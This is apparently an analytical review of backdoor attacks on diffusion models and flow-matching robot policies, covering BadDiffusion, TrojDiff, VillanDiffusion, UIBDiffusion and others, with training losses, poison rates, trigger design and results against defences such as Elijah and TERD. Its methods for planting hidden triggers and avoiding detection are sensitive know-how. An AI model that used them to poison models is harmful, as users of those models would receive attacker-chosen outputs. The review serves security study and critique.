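At the noisiest steps the mixture contains hardly any of the target, so the trigger is the best available clue to the image the network should recover. Ordinary noise offers no such clue, because the training program draws it independently of the image. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) gives this explanation of TrojDiff, in which structure in the noise carries information about the clean image and the attacker makes that information reliable by repeatedly pairing the same trigger with the same target data. The paper cautions that TrojDiff's results do not by themselves establish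 that learning the trigger replaces learning the target data.

A clean network learns to predict ε. If a backdoored network did the same, the usual sampler would subtract the noise but leave the trigger behind. BadDiffusion therefore trains the network, on poisoned examples, to predict

ε + s_t·δ, where s_t = (1 − √(1 − β_t))·√(1 − ᾱ_t) / β_t.

Since β_t is small, s_t is very close to half of √(1 − ᾱ_t), so s_t is about 0.3 at the first of the two steps above and 0.5 at the second. The DDPM sampler multiplies the network's prediction by β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) before subtracting it, which turns the trigger's part into (1 − √(1 − β_t))·δ. This is exactly the amount of trigger that the altered forward process adds at step t, so the user's unmodified sampler removes the trigger step by step.

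TrojDiff trains the network to predict only the noise ε, even when the trigger is present. An ordinary sampler would then subtract too much noise and none of the trigger, so Chen and colleagues wrote a sampler that accounts for both. The attacker must get this sampler to run whenever the trigger is used. This requirement makes the attack much less threatening, because someone who can replace the sampling program could make it output the target without any backdoor.

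### BadDiffusion's results

In its main tests, BadDiffusion fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model for 50 passes over the data, using two triggers (a grey box and a stop sign, both 14 × 14 pixels) and five target images. The ranges below show how results varied across the five targets.

| Poison rate | SSIM, grey box | SSIM, stop sign | FID, grey box | FID, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31–0.63 | 0.27–0.65 | 8.2–9.9 | 8.1–8.8 |
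| 10% | 0.94–0.98 | 0.92–0.99 | 8.4–11.0 | 7.4–7.8 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 8.1–12.9 | 7.7–8.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.4–20.1 | 7.7–8.1 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.3–55.4 | 7.2–8.0 |

At a 5% poison rate, the output only partly resembles the target for all ten pairs of trigger and target. The lowest tested rate at which the attack works well is 10%. These results don't support the conclusion in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* that 5% is sufficient in most settings.

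The two triggers succeed at about the same rates, but the grey box does much more damage. Images without the trigger remain good even at 90% with the stop sign, but deteriorate badly for most targets with the grey box. The researchers suggest that a simple trigger may make training collapse more easily. Enlarging the grey box to 18 × 18 pixels raised the SSIM for the hat target from 0.31 to 0.94, and shrinking it to 4 × 4 reduced the SSIM to 0.03. Changing the stop sign's size had an irregular effect. An attacker can therefore benefit from choosing the trigger carefully, even before optimising it.

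Nearly every backdoored model in the table has a better FID than the unaltered model's 14.83, but the backdoored models also had 50 extra passes of training. The proper comparison is with a model fine-tuned on clean data alone. The paper gives that model's FID as about 28.59 and calls it better than 14.83. Lower FID is better, so either the figure or the claim must be wrong.

On CelebA-HQ, the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a cat. The MSE fell to 0.003 at a poison rate of 20% and to 0.0003 at 30%, and FID stayed below the clean model's 8.43. With a grey box as the trigger and the hat as the target, the MSE was still 0.066 at 20%, so a poison rate that works for one trigger-target pair can fail for another on the same model.

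The researchers also found that clipping the sampler's estimate of the clean image to the range from −1 to 1 at every step is a simple countermeasure that largely disables the backdoor. For the grey box and the hat at 20%, clipping reduced the SSIM from 1.00 to 0.28 and left FID almost unchanged.

### Failure under other samplers

BadDiffusion's backdoor works with the DDPM sampler but not with faster deterministic ones such as DDIM and DPM-Solver. At a 10% poison rate, with the stop sign as both the trigger and the target image, the MSE from the target was 0.009 under DDPM, 0.128 under DDIM and 0.130 under DPM-Solver. A clean model, which has never learned the target, scores 0.148. A user can therefore disable the backdoor just by choosing DDIM for speed.

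Chou and colleagues trace the failure to the sampler's randomness. DDPM sampling adds fresh noise at each step and follows a stochastic differential equation. Deterministic DDIM sampling follows an ordinary differential equation, in which the term containing the network's prediction has an extra factor of ½. A prediction that removes the right amount of trigger under DDPM therefore removes only half as much under DDIM, and the remaining trigger builds up.

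The solution is to double the trigger's share of the prediction. For a sampler whose randomness is ζ, the network has to predict

ε + (2 / (1 + ζ))·s_t·δ,

where ζ = 1 stands for DDPM and ζ = 0 for deterministic samplers. (This is the special case for BadDiffusion's forward process, in the notation used here.) With ζ = 1 the formula gives BadDiffusion's own rule. With ζ = 0 the trigger's weight becomes about √(1 − ᾱ_t), which is 0.6 and almost 1 at the two steps above.

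Chou and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models for 100 passes with the deterministic version. The table gives the SSIM for the stop sign trigger and the hat target. The DDPM row comes from BadDiffusion, which used 50 passes.

| Sampler | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (BadDiffusion) | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DDIM | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| PNDM | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
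| UniPC | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The correction clearly works, although the claim that about 10% is enough is again generous. The evidence that it works across many samplers is weaker than it seems. For most poison rates, the published values for UniPC, DEIS and four versions of DPM-Solver are identical to three digits, as are those for PNDM, Heun and LMSD. Different samplers should not give such closely matching results, so the tests may cover fewer distinct samplers than the paper lists.

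The attacker also has to guess which kind of sampler the user will choose, because neither version of the loss suits both kinds. DDIM has a setting, η, that adds randomness. In an appendix, Chou and colleagues report that as η falls, the deterministic version of VillanDiffusion gets closer to its target while BadDiffusion gets further away. In one sentence of the main text, they state the opposite for BadDiffusion, which contradicts their own theory.

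With most deterministic samplers, clipping failed to remove VillanDiffusion's backdoor and made ordinary images worse. Models other than a small DDPM were harder to attack. For a latent diffusion model with the stop sign and the hat, Chou and colleagues report success at a poison rate of 70%. For a score-based model, they reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% only after adding triggered noise examples equal to 70% of the training set.

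### TrojDiff's results

TrojDiff can also make the model generate varied images of a chosen class. Chen and colleagues tried three targets: a class from the training data (horses for CIFAR-10, and smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths for CelebA), a class from outside it (handwritten eights), and a single picture of Mickey Mouse. The trigger was either a Hello Kitty picture blended into the noise at γ = 0.6 or a white patch in the corner. For the horse attack, each training batch included a second copy of its horses with the trigger added. Horses are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so about one example in eleven carried the trigger.

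A separate classifier judged whether the generated images belonged to the target class. The values are attack success rates.

| Target class | Trigger | CIFAR-10, DDPM | CIFAR-10, DDIM | CelebA, DDPM | CelebA, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training data | Hello Kitty | 90.1% | 87.3% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| From the training data | White patch | 79.3% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Handwritten eights | Hello Kitty | 99.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
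| Handwritten eights | White patch | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The same classifier recognises only 90.0% of real horse photographs in the test set, so the Hello Kitty trigger did about as well as this measure allows. With Mickey Mouse as the target, the MSE never exceeded 0.0006. TrojDiff uses its own modified version of DDIM, so its DDIM results don't conflict with BadDiffusion's failure. Chen and colleagues compared FID with a model fine-tuned for the same time on clean data, which is a fairer baseline than BadDiffusion's. On CIFAR-10 with DDPM, the clean model scored 4.60 and the backdoored ones between 4.59 and 4.81.

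They also varied the strength of the trigger. At γ = 0.9, triggered noise looks much like ordinary noise, and the ASR for horses fell to 83.4% under DDPM. At γ = 0.3, little randomness is left, and traces of Hello Kitty appeared in the generated images. The white patch needs some randomness too. When Chen and colleagues made it perfectly white, the share of generated eights that fell within the range of real ones dropped from 75.3% to 40.1%, and a grey patch appeared in the corner of the output. They explain that the network can't turn identical pixels into varied ones. Allowing 10% noise within the patch prevented this.

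A trigger in the starting noise shifts the noise's distribution. Truong and Le later used this shift as the starting point for learning a trigger.

### Image style as a trigger

Gungnir, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, targets models that edit or restyle an image the user supplies. The trigger is the style of that image. The attack adds no pattern to the starting noise and uses no c(t) term.

Training on pairs of styled images and targets with the usual loss failed to plant the backdoor and degraded the model's normal output. The next attempt trained the network to output x_t − target on poisoned examples. This is everything in the mixture x_t except the target, and the sampler subtracts it as if it were noise. The backdoor now worked, but it activated for every input. At high noise levels all mixtures look alike, whatever the original image, so the network treated noise as the trigger.

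Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the backdoor on only some of the steps and left the others unchanged. They call the trained steps the "first" steps of the backward process, which would normally mean the noisiest. But they argue that the image is still recognisable when t is small, so they probably mean the least noisy. BadDiffusion, by contrast, has to train at every noise level because its trigger is present from the start.

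### Words in a prompt

Text-to-image models have another input that an attacker can use. *BadBlocks* (2025) accordingly separates attacks in the noise space from attacks in the text space. A trigger word reaches the network through the prompt at every step, separately from the noisy image, so it doesn't have to survive the forward process. For a triggered prompt p′ and a target image y, VillanDiffusion's loss is

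‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·y + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε, t, p′)‖².

An attacker can plant a text trigger by training the model as usual on text paired with the wrong image. The starting noise stays random, so the attacker has no pattern in it to search for. The network predicts only the added noise, ε, and the loss does not depend on the sampler.

The claim that data poisoning can't backdoor a diffusion model therefore applies only to triggers in the noise. When training images have captions, the attacker again has labels to falsify. *BackdoorDM* describes one attack that only mislabels training images with the target's text prompt and leaves the diffusion process unchanged.

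Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with ten triggers, each placed at the end of the caption, and kept the text encoder fixed. They used every training caption both with and without the trigger, which they define as a poison rate of 100%. The made-up word "mignneko" worked well on two data sets, one of celebrity portraits and one of Pokémon. The word "anonymous" worked on the portraits but poorly on the Pokémon. There, adding it barely changed the encoder's representation of the caption, so the model produced the target about equally often with and without it. The choice of trigger matters for words too, but an attacker can compare candidates by running the text encoder, without generating any images.

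Other attacks don't need to retrain the diffusion model on poisoned data. RickRolling alters the text encoder and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, EvilEdit needs no training data because the attacker directly edits a small number of weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the image.

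## Why single-pass optimisation does not carry over to diffusion models

With a classifier or a vision-language model, an attacker gets the gradient for a trigger from one evaluation of the network. Truong and Le claim that trigger optimisation methods that use this gradient can't be applied directly to diffusion models, which rely on "thousands of iterative denoising steps" rather than a single pass. "Thousands" is an exaggeration, since the standard model uses 1,000 steps and many DDIM users take 50 or fewer.

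Li and colleagues make a similar claim, but their reasons don't involve the number of steps. In an appendix on bi-level optimisation, they argue that methods for classifiers don't extend easily to diffusion models because the attacker has to control the training procedure, whereas the attacker of a classifier only has to add poisoned data. They also consider the backdoor objective harder to design for diffusion models. Their point about control is weak, because LIRA, one of the classifier attacks they cite, also requires control of training. Control also affects how an attacker plants a backdoor more than how they find a trigger, and an attacker who controls training can still lack a useful gradient.

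A long sampling process could make triggers harder to optimise because of the loss, the memory it uses, the size of the gradients, or the noise that some samplers add. These problems have different solutions.

### The objective

Single-pass optimisation does not carry over to diffusion models because one evaluation of the network doesn't produce the generated image. The attacker wants a particular image y, so the natural loss is the distance between y and the generated image. This distance has a gradient, just as a classification loss does, so the lack of a class boundary isn't an obstacle in itself.

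The teacher forcing used with language models has no equivalent here. Nobody knows in advance which intermediate images would lead from ε + δ to y, because the path depends on the network's own predictions.

The attacker could instead reuse the loss that plants the backdoor, which needs only one evaluation at a random step. For a poisoned example, Li and colleagues use the loss

‖ε + r_t δ − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t y + (1 − √ᾱ_t)δ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, t)‖²,

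where r_t is very close to √(1 − ᾱ_t). Suppose the attacker keeps a clean network fixed and minimises this loss over δ alone. At δ = 0, both trigger terms vanish and the ordinary denoising loss on the target remains:

‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, t)‖².

A low loss is not evidence that a trigger steers generation. The mixture already contains the target, so a clean network can reach a low loss without a trigger, even if it never generates the target. Near step 670, for example, the target's weight √ᾱ_t is 0.1. A network that outputs the entire mixture as its noise estimate is then wrong by only about 0.1 at a white pixel, which adds 0.01 to the loss.

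Minimising the loss might still lead to a useful trigger. A toy example, which does not come from any of these papers, gives a mixed answer. Imagine images of a single pixel whose value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and a network that estimates the noise as accurately as possible. For a target value y, the one-step loss is lowest at

δ = y / (1 − 0.75√ᾱ_t).

The trigger that minimises the loss is about y at the noisiest steps and rises to 4y at the cleanest. With a deterministic sampler, the trigger that centres the output on y is 2y, so minimising the loss gives the right direction but a different size at every step. BadDiffusion's version for DDPM, in which r_t is half as large, does worse. From about step 280 of 1,000 upwards, the trigger that minimises its loss has the opposite sign to the target.

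Another single-pass option is to evaluate the network once during generation and compare its estimate of the clean image, x̂_0, with y. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes ReFL, a similar method with a harmless purpose, which fine-tunes a model to raise a reward (a score that another network gives to an image). ReFL computes the reward from a single estimate at one of the last 20 of 50 steps, when the image is almost finished.

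This doesn't help an attacker whose trigger is in the starting noise, because no single evaluation of the network has both δ as an input and a good guess of the image. At the first step δ is an input, but the guess is blurry because the noise could correspond to almost any image. The guess is good late in the process, but by then δ is no longer an input and its effect has passed through all the earlier steps.

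### Memory

An attacker who wants the gradient of the finished image has to backpropagate through the whole sampler, which normally requires storing the values every layer produced in the forward pass. Li and colleagues conclude that this storage makes long sampling infeasible, and they use a shortened sampler when they optimise the trigger.

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) present AlignProp, which sends the gradient of a reward back through the sampler to the model's weights. Training Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB of graphics memory, so they estimated that a chain of 50 evaluations would take about 1 TB. They halved this by training about 800,000 added weights instead of the model's own 800 million. Checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the others when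 they are needed, then reduced it to 15 GB. Clark and colleagues also use checkpointing in their method, DRaFT, and store only the input to each sampling step.

For a small model, the stored images take up very little space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 4 bytes each, so all 1,000 intermediate images need about 12.3 MB per sample, or 390 MB for a batch of 32. These figures were calculated for this report. The program also needs enough memory for one network evaluation at a time. If the sampler adds random noise, the program can recreate it from the random seed.

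The remaining problem is time. With 1,000 sampling steps, one update of the trigger takes 2,000 forward passes, half of them to recompute discarded values, and 1,000 backward passes, whereas a classifier needs one of each. This is slow but possible. A 2026 claim that Stable Diffusion's denoising doesn't support backpropagation is hard to reconcile with AlignProp and DRaFT, which both backpropagate through it.

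### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient has to pass through every step between the finished image and the starting noise. By the chain rule,

∂x_0/∂δ = J_1 J_2 ⋯ J_T, where J_t = ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t.

Each J_t is a matrix that describes how a small change in the image before a step alters the image after it. Simple arithmetic, again not from the papers, illustrates the risk. If every step shrank a change by 1%, only 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004 of it would remain after 1,000 steps, while enlarging it by 1% per step would multiply it by 1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000. Over 50 steps, the same rates give total factors of about 0.6 and 1.6, but a 50-step sampler takes larger steps, so its factor per step would usually be further from 1.

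Real samplers may not behave like either case. In the one-pixel example with a deterministic sampler, the product over all 1,000 steps is about 0.5, which is usable. The size of the gradients therefore has to be measured, and the experiments on reward fine-tuning are the best available evidence.

Clark and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and report better results than with reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the reward's gradient. However, the gradients exploded as they passed through more steps, and limiting their size only partly solved the problem. When they fine-tuned for a score of aesthetic quality, results got worse once the gradient passed through more than the last ten steps, and using only the last step gave the most improvement for the computing time used.

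Prabhudesai and colleagues had a different problem, which they call over-optimisation. With full backpropagation, the gradients were strong enough to push their model to an extreme solution that scored well. The model collapsed within two training epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. They solved this by stopping the gradient at a new random step each time. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which uses AlignProp to generate stereo image pairs, also describes full backpropagation as leading to collapse. This would matter less to an attacker, who wants the same image from every triggered input, but the model must still behave normally without the trigger.

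Neither team's remedy works for a trigger in the starting noise. The network uses its weights at every step, so a gradient through the last step alone still improves them. But the trigger enters before the first step, so the gradient with respect to δ is exactly zero if backpropagation stops anywhere before that point. A trigger in a prompt or in an image to be edited is easier to optimise in this respect, because the network receives it at every step.

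Methods that optimise the starting noise are a closer comparison. DOODL, for example, backpropagates through the entire sampler to improve the noise for a single image. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2024) reports that DOODL takes about 10 minutes per image and that a similar method, D-Flow, takes about 40. Usable gradients can therefore reach the starting noise, but the optimisation is slow. The attacker also has a harder task, because these methods optimise the noise for each image separately, while a trigger has to work with whatever noise the sampler draws. This means the attacker has to average the gradient over many starting points.

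### Fresh noise

The attacker can differentiate through DDPM sampling, even though it adds fresh noise during generation, by holding the random draws constant. Clark and colleagues report that ancestral sampling, which adds noise in this way, performs about as well as DDIM in their fine-tuning. But they optimise weights, which act at every step, whereas a trigger in the starting noise enters only once and its effect has to last until the end of generation.

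The one-pixel example shows how large the difference can be. This calculation is also new. At step 1,000 of the usual schedule, √ᾱ_T = 0.0064. Suppose the trigger raises the starting noise by 0.15, the maximum change that Truong and Le allow. The starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the images have one of 0.5, so a deterministic sampler halves any difference in the starting noise, and the output rises by 0.075.

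An ideal stochastic sampler works differently. It draws an image at random from all those that the forward process could have turned into x_T. The average of these images is

0.25√ᾱ_T · x_T = 0.0016·x_T,

to a very good approximation. The trigger therefore raises the output by only 0.0016 × 0.15, or about 0.0002, on average. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, this is about three hundredths of a level, compared with almost ten levels under the deterministic sampler.

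The network's single guess at step 1,000 is the same average, so it also moves by 0.0002. Because of this blur problem, an attacker who used that guess to predict the result of deterministic sampling would underestimate the trigger's effect by a factor of about 300.

The example describes an ideal network, and a trained one may respond more strongly to unusual inputs. If a trigger shifts a fifth of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values by 0.15, it moves the noise by 3.7 standard deviations in the trigger's direction. Such noise will rarely have appeared in training, so the network's response could be quite different from the calculated one. Real images also have a much more complicated distribution than a single normal curve.

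Even so, the calculation raises a question about the attack by Truong and Le. They look for a trigger that brings a clean model's output close to the target, and their experimental settings specify a stochastic solver with 1,000 steps. If they also used this solver to search for the trigger, a trigger of that size would hardly change an ideal network's output. So either the real network is far from ideal on triggered noise, or the search used a different procedure.

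Fresh noise matters less once the attacker trains the model to respond to the trigger at every noise level, as in BadDiffusion. An attacker can also search for the trigger with a deterministic sampler and plant it for use with a stochastic one, although a trigger that steers one sampler may help little with the other.

### Few-step generators

If the number of steps were the only problem, one-step generators would avoid it. Developers usually make these generators by distillation, training a student network to reproduce in one or a few steps what a teacher network produces in many. SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, for example, were distilled from Stable Diffusion models.

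Eyring and colleagues chose one-step generators because they avoid backpropagating through a long chain. Their method, ReNO, improves the starting noise ε for a given prompt p by gradient ascent on

C(G(ε, p)) + (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2,

where G is the generator, C combines several models of human preference, and d is the number of values in ε. The last two terms keep the noise at a typical length. ReNO runs for at most 50 updates and takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, compared with the 10 to 40 minutes of the multi-step methods. The researchers still limit the size of the gradient, so a single step doesn't remove every source of instability. Reward optimisation for few-step models has continued since then. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, mentions a method for models that generate in two steps.

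An attacker could use the same property. With a one-step generator, the loss

‖G(ε + δ) − y‖²,

averaged over many draws of ε, compares the finished image with the target and needs only one evaluation per draw. The problem then has the same form as trigger optimisation for a classifier. Planting the backdoor also becomes more like training a classifier, because the attacker again has pairs of inputs and desired outputs.

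The change in what the network computes matters as much as the smaller number of steps. An ordinary diffusion network evaluated once at step 1,000 returns a blurred average, while a student that imitates a deterministic sampler returns a finished image. In the one-pixel example, a perfect student would turn a 0.15 shift in the noise into a 0.075 shift in the image in a single pass.

ReNO is evidence that the gradients are useful, but it is not a backdoor attack. It finds new noise for each prompt, so it doesn't test whether one faint pattern could steer every image. When Eyring and colleagues tried to make one colour as strong as possible in a picture of a car, the car changed colour first, followed by the background, but the image didn't turn entirely red or blue. They explain that this happens because the noise stays close to its usual distribution and a well-trained model keeps producing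 plausible images. A small trigger in a clean generator would probably be limited in the same way, so the attacker would still need to train the model to reach an arbitrary target.

### Flow-matching robot policies

A similar claim about multi-step generation comes from robotics. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some of these models write movements as a series of tokens, like a language model. Others use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. For a correct movement A, random noise ε and a time τ between 0 and 1, the developer forms the mixture

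A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

and trains the network to predict the direction from noise to movement, A − ε. To generate a movement, a numerical solver starts from noise and follows the predicted directions.

An and colleagues state that backdoor attacks on token-based models can't be directly applied to flow-matching models. To test this, they adapted BadVLA, one such attack, to the flow-matching model π₀. They compared the adapted attack with FlowHijack on four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robotics benchmark. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks that the robot fails when the trigger is present. The FlowHijack rows show the version that adds a small constant error to each movement.

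| Trigger | Attack | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | BadVLA, adapted | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White patch | FlowHijack | 86.7% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| State of an object | BadVLA, adapted | 62.2% | 11.2% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| State of an object | FlowHijack | 64.4% | 100% | 73.1% | 91.1% |
| Background detail | BadVLA, adapted | 67.1% | 11.7% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
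| Background detail | FlowHijack | 88.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

With an ordinary white patch, the adapted attack works in at least 95% of tasks and beats this version of FlowHijack in every group, so the generation process clearly does not prevent it from working. BadVLA does poorly in two of the four groups when the trigger is subtle, such as an upside-down cup. An and colleagues suggest that this is because BadVLA is designed to make the model's visual features differ between triggered and clean images, while the model has learned to ignore small differences such as the position of a cup. If so, the cause is in the vision part of the model and has little to do with multi-step generation.

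The ASR is also lenient, since any failed task counts as a successful attack. After the BadVLA attack with the white patch, the robot failed 27% of the LIBERO-10 tasks even without the trigger, compared with about 15% for the unaltered model.

FlowHijack plants a backdoor using triggers that are chosen by hand rather than optimised. The triggers are placed in the camera's view, so the starting noise remains random. During training, the backdoor loss uses an evaluation of the network at one random time in the first 40% of the path, and no gradient passes through the solver. Planting a backdoor in a multi-step generator therefore requires only single evaluations of the network, as in BadDiffusion.

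Single-pass trigger optimisation might also work better on these robot models than on an unconditional image generator, although FlowHijack doesn't try it. At τ = 0 the network receives only noise, the camera image and the instruction. Adding the noise to its prediction gives the average of all movements that fit the scene. A scene and an instruction often allow only a few similar movements, so this average should be close to what the robot does. An attacker could then adjust a pattern in the camera image to push the average towards a harmful movement. If the scene allows two very different movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, the average may match neither, and the method would have the same difficulty as with images.

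### Principle and expense

Checkpointing can overcome the memory problem by using more computing time. The gradient problem mostly makes optimisation over long chains slower and less stable, rather than impossible. DOODL and D-Flow can still use gradients that reach the starting noise.

When the trigger is in the starting noise of an ordinary diffusion model, the objective can't be computed in a single pass, because one evaluation of the model doesn't produce the generated image. This is a limit in principle, which a faster computer can't remove. Stochastic samplers, unlike deterministic ones, have a second such limit, because the fresh noise they add can erase most of a trigger's effect on a clean model.

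Truong and Le are therefore right that the classifier methods don't transfer unchanged to a standard diffusion model, but the number of steps alone is a poor explanation. An attacker can still optimise the trigger by running the sampler during the search, with all its steps or fewer. They can also avoid the sampler by finding the trigger on another kind of model, such as a classifier, and hoping it also works on the diffusion model.

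## Triggers optimised on a classifier and used in a diffusion model

An attacker can find a trigger on an image classifier, where one pass through the network gives the gradient, and then train a diffusion model to respond to it. The search doesn't run a sampler, so it avoids the problems of memory, time and unstable gradients. However, its loss measures only how well the trigger fools the classifier. Truong and Le instead search for their trigger on the clean diffusion model.

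The main example is *UIBDiffusion*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025.

### How UIBDiffusion finds its trigger

The method starts from universal adversarial perturbations, the small patterns that make a classifier err on most images. The original algorithm builds such a pattern v by going through the images one at a time. If the classifier C still gives x_i + v the same label as x_i, the algorithm looks for the smallest addition that changes it:

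min over d of ‖d‖₂, such that C(x_i + v + d) ≠ C(x_i).

It adds d to v, shrinks the result if it exceeds a size limit, and moves on to the next image.

Han and colleagues found that these patterns made weak triggers for diffusion models. They therefore train a generator network, which turns random noise into a faint pattern τ and a distortion f that moves pixels slightly. The generator learns to maximise

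H(C(x ⊗ f + τ), C(x)),

where x ⊗ f is the distorted image and H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs for the altered and the original image. At every step the program rescales τ so that its largest value equals a fixed limit. The attacker then discards f and keeps τ as the trigger.

This objective includes neither the diffusion model nor the target image, so the same trigger can be used whether the target is a hat, a shoe or a cat. However, the search can't favour patterns that lead to any of these targets. The loss also measures the combined effect of τ and f, and the published results don't include how often τ alone fools the classifier.

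### Planting the trigger and the results

To plant the backdoor, Han and colleagues use VillanDiffusion's training loss. Where VillanDiffusion pastes a visible trigger over part of a photograph x, they use

r = x + sτ,

where s sets the trigger's strength. The rest of the training is the same.

On CIFAR-10 with the hat as the target, *UIBDiffusion* reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion with a fixed trigger. The SSIM was 0.98 for UIBDiffusion and 0.69 for VillanDiffusion. At a poison rate of 10%, VillanDiffusion's SSIM also reached 0.99, so the learned trigger's advantage is limited to low poison rates. Triggers optimised against two different classifiers, VGG and ResNet, both gave a 100% ASR at 5%. With a stronger trigger (s = 0.1), a poison rate of 2% was enough to produce the target every time, although some copies of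 the target were poor.

The attack is much less effective on score-based models (NCSN). The table compares results for a DDPM with a shoe as the target and an NCSN with the hat as the target.

| Poison rate | DDPM, ASR | DDPM, FID | NCSN, ASR | NCSN, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.3 | 0% | 24.2 |
| 5% | 100% | 19.1 | – | – |
| 50% | 100% | 22.8 | 12% | 41.8 |
| 70% | 100% | 26.6 | 29% | 30.5 |
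| 90% | 100% | 38.0 | 34% | 38.6 |
| 98% | – | – | 82% | 73.3 |

An attack that needs 98% poisoned data and triples the FID is weak evidence for the claim that one trigger is effective on all diffusion models. The evidence for latent diffusion models is unclear. Han and colleagues report a 100% ASR on CelebA-HQ at a 20% poison rate, but they describe the attacked model as a latent diffusion model in the main text and as a DDPM in the appendix.

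The results across samplers are better, with an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 for all eleven. FID was better with the deterministic samplers than with the stochastic ones. These results are due in large part to VillanDiffusion's loss, which already adjusts to the type of sampler.

Han and colleagues also tested two defences that try to recover the trigger from a suspect model, Elijah and TERD. Elijah reduced BadDiffusion's ASR to 0% at all seven poison rates but left UIBDiffusion's at 100%, and the pattern it recovered for UIBDiffusion did not activate the backdoor. At a poison rate of 70%, the attempted repair also damaged the model, raising FID by almost 15 points. TERD detected all the noise that carried a grey box or a stop sign but none that carried the learned trigger. According to one sentence in the appendix, Elijah can detect this trigger, which contradicts the main results. The paper's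 explanation, that faint patterns without clear structure are hard to recover, is a hypothesis.

### Why a classifier's weakness might help a generator

According to *UIBDiffusion*, a backdoor in a diffusion model needs a trigger that clearly shifts the distribution of the starting noise, and τ causes a shift similar to that of earlier triggers. The main evidence is a comparison with an original universal perturbation, which reached an ASR of 43.75% and an MSE of 0.092, while τ reached 100% and 0.0005. Han and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the original perturbation shifting the noise only slightly.

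The classifier plays no role in this explanation, because adding any fixed pattern to the noise shifts its mean by exactly that pattern, wherever the pattern came from. The comparison also doesn't give the sizes of the two patterns. If the original perturbation was smaller, that alone could explain the lower ASR. A random pattern as large as τ would be an obvious control, but the paper doesn't include one.

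Optimising the trigger on a classifier could still help. Both networks learn from photographs, so a pattern that strongly affects one may be easy for the other to detect. But the diffusion model has to detect the trigger in almost pure noise, whereas the classifier is given clear images.

The ASR values for DDPM may also come from very few images. Han and colleagues generated 10,000 images to compute FID, MSE and SSIM, and sampled 100 to test the score-based model, but they don't say how many they used to compute the ASR on DDPM. The value 43.75% is exactly 7 out of 16, and 56% is close to 9 out of 16.

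### Hard to see and easy to learn

A trigger can be too faint for people to see and also too faint for a diffusion model to learn. A standard result in statistics, which the paper doesn't use, sets a limit. Ordinary starting noise and noise shifted by δ overlap, so no model can always tell them apart. If a model generates the target from a share p₁ of triggered starts and p₀ of ordinary ones, then

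p₁ − p₀ ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖/2) − 1,

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit depends on the trigger's total size and not on its direction, so optimisation against a classifier can't raise it.

For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues report a maximum change of 0.04 per pixel value and a total size of 1.80. The limit is then 63%, so a model with a 100% ASR would also generate the target from at least 37% of ordinary starts. The FID of around 19 rules this out. If the sizes refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, they double in the model's range of −1 to 1, but at least 7% of ordinary starts would still produce the target.

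The pattern in the starting noise is therefore probably stronger than these sizes suggest. They describe the poisoned training images, which contain sτ, while the paper labels the triggered starting noise "Noise+τ". The paper compares values of 0.05 and 0.1 for s, so the full τ would be 10 to 20 times as strong. An unpoisoned DDPM also generates black images from the triggered noise, which suggests a strong pattern. If this reading is right, the claim of invisibility applies only to the training images. Even there, invisibility would not hide the attack, because at a poison rate of 5% the training data would pair 2,500 faintly altered photographs with the same picture of a hat.

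Larger images make a faint trigger easier to learn. On CelebA-HQ, the maximum change was 0.05, about the same as on CIFAR-10, but the total size of the change was 12.74 because the images have 64 times as many pixels. The limit is then practically 100%. Score-based models make the same pattern harder to learn because their much stronger starting noise hides it better. This may be why the attack needed so much poisoned data on those models.

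A trigger large enough to detect may still be hard to learn, because learning also depends on the network and its training. The search on the classifier limits the change to each pixel, which affects visibility, but does not measure how quickly a diffusion model learns the pattern.

### DIFF2: a diffusion model that protects a classifier

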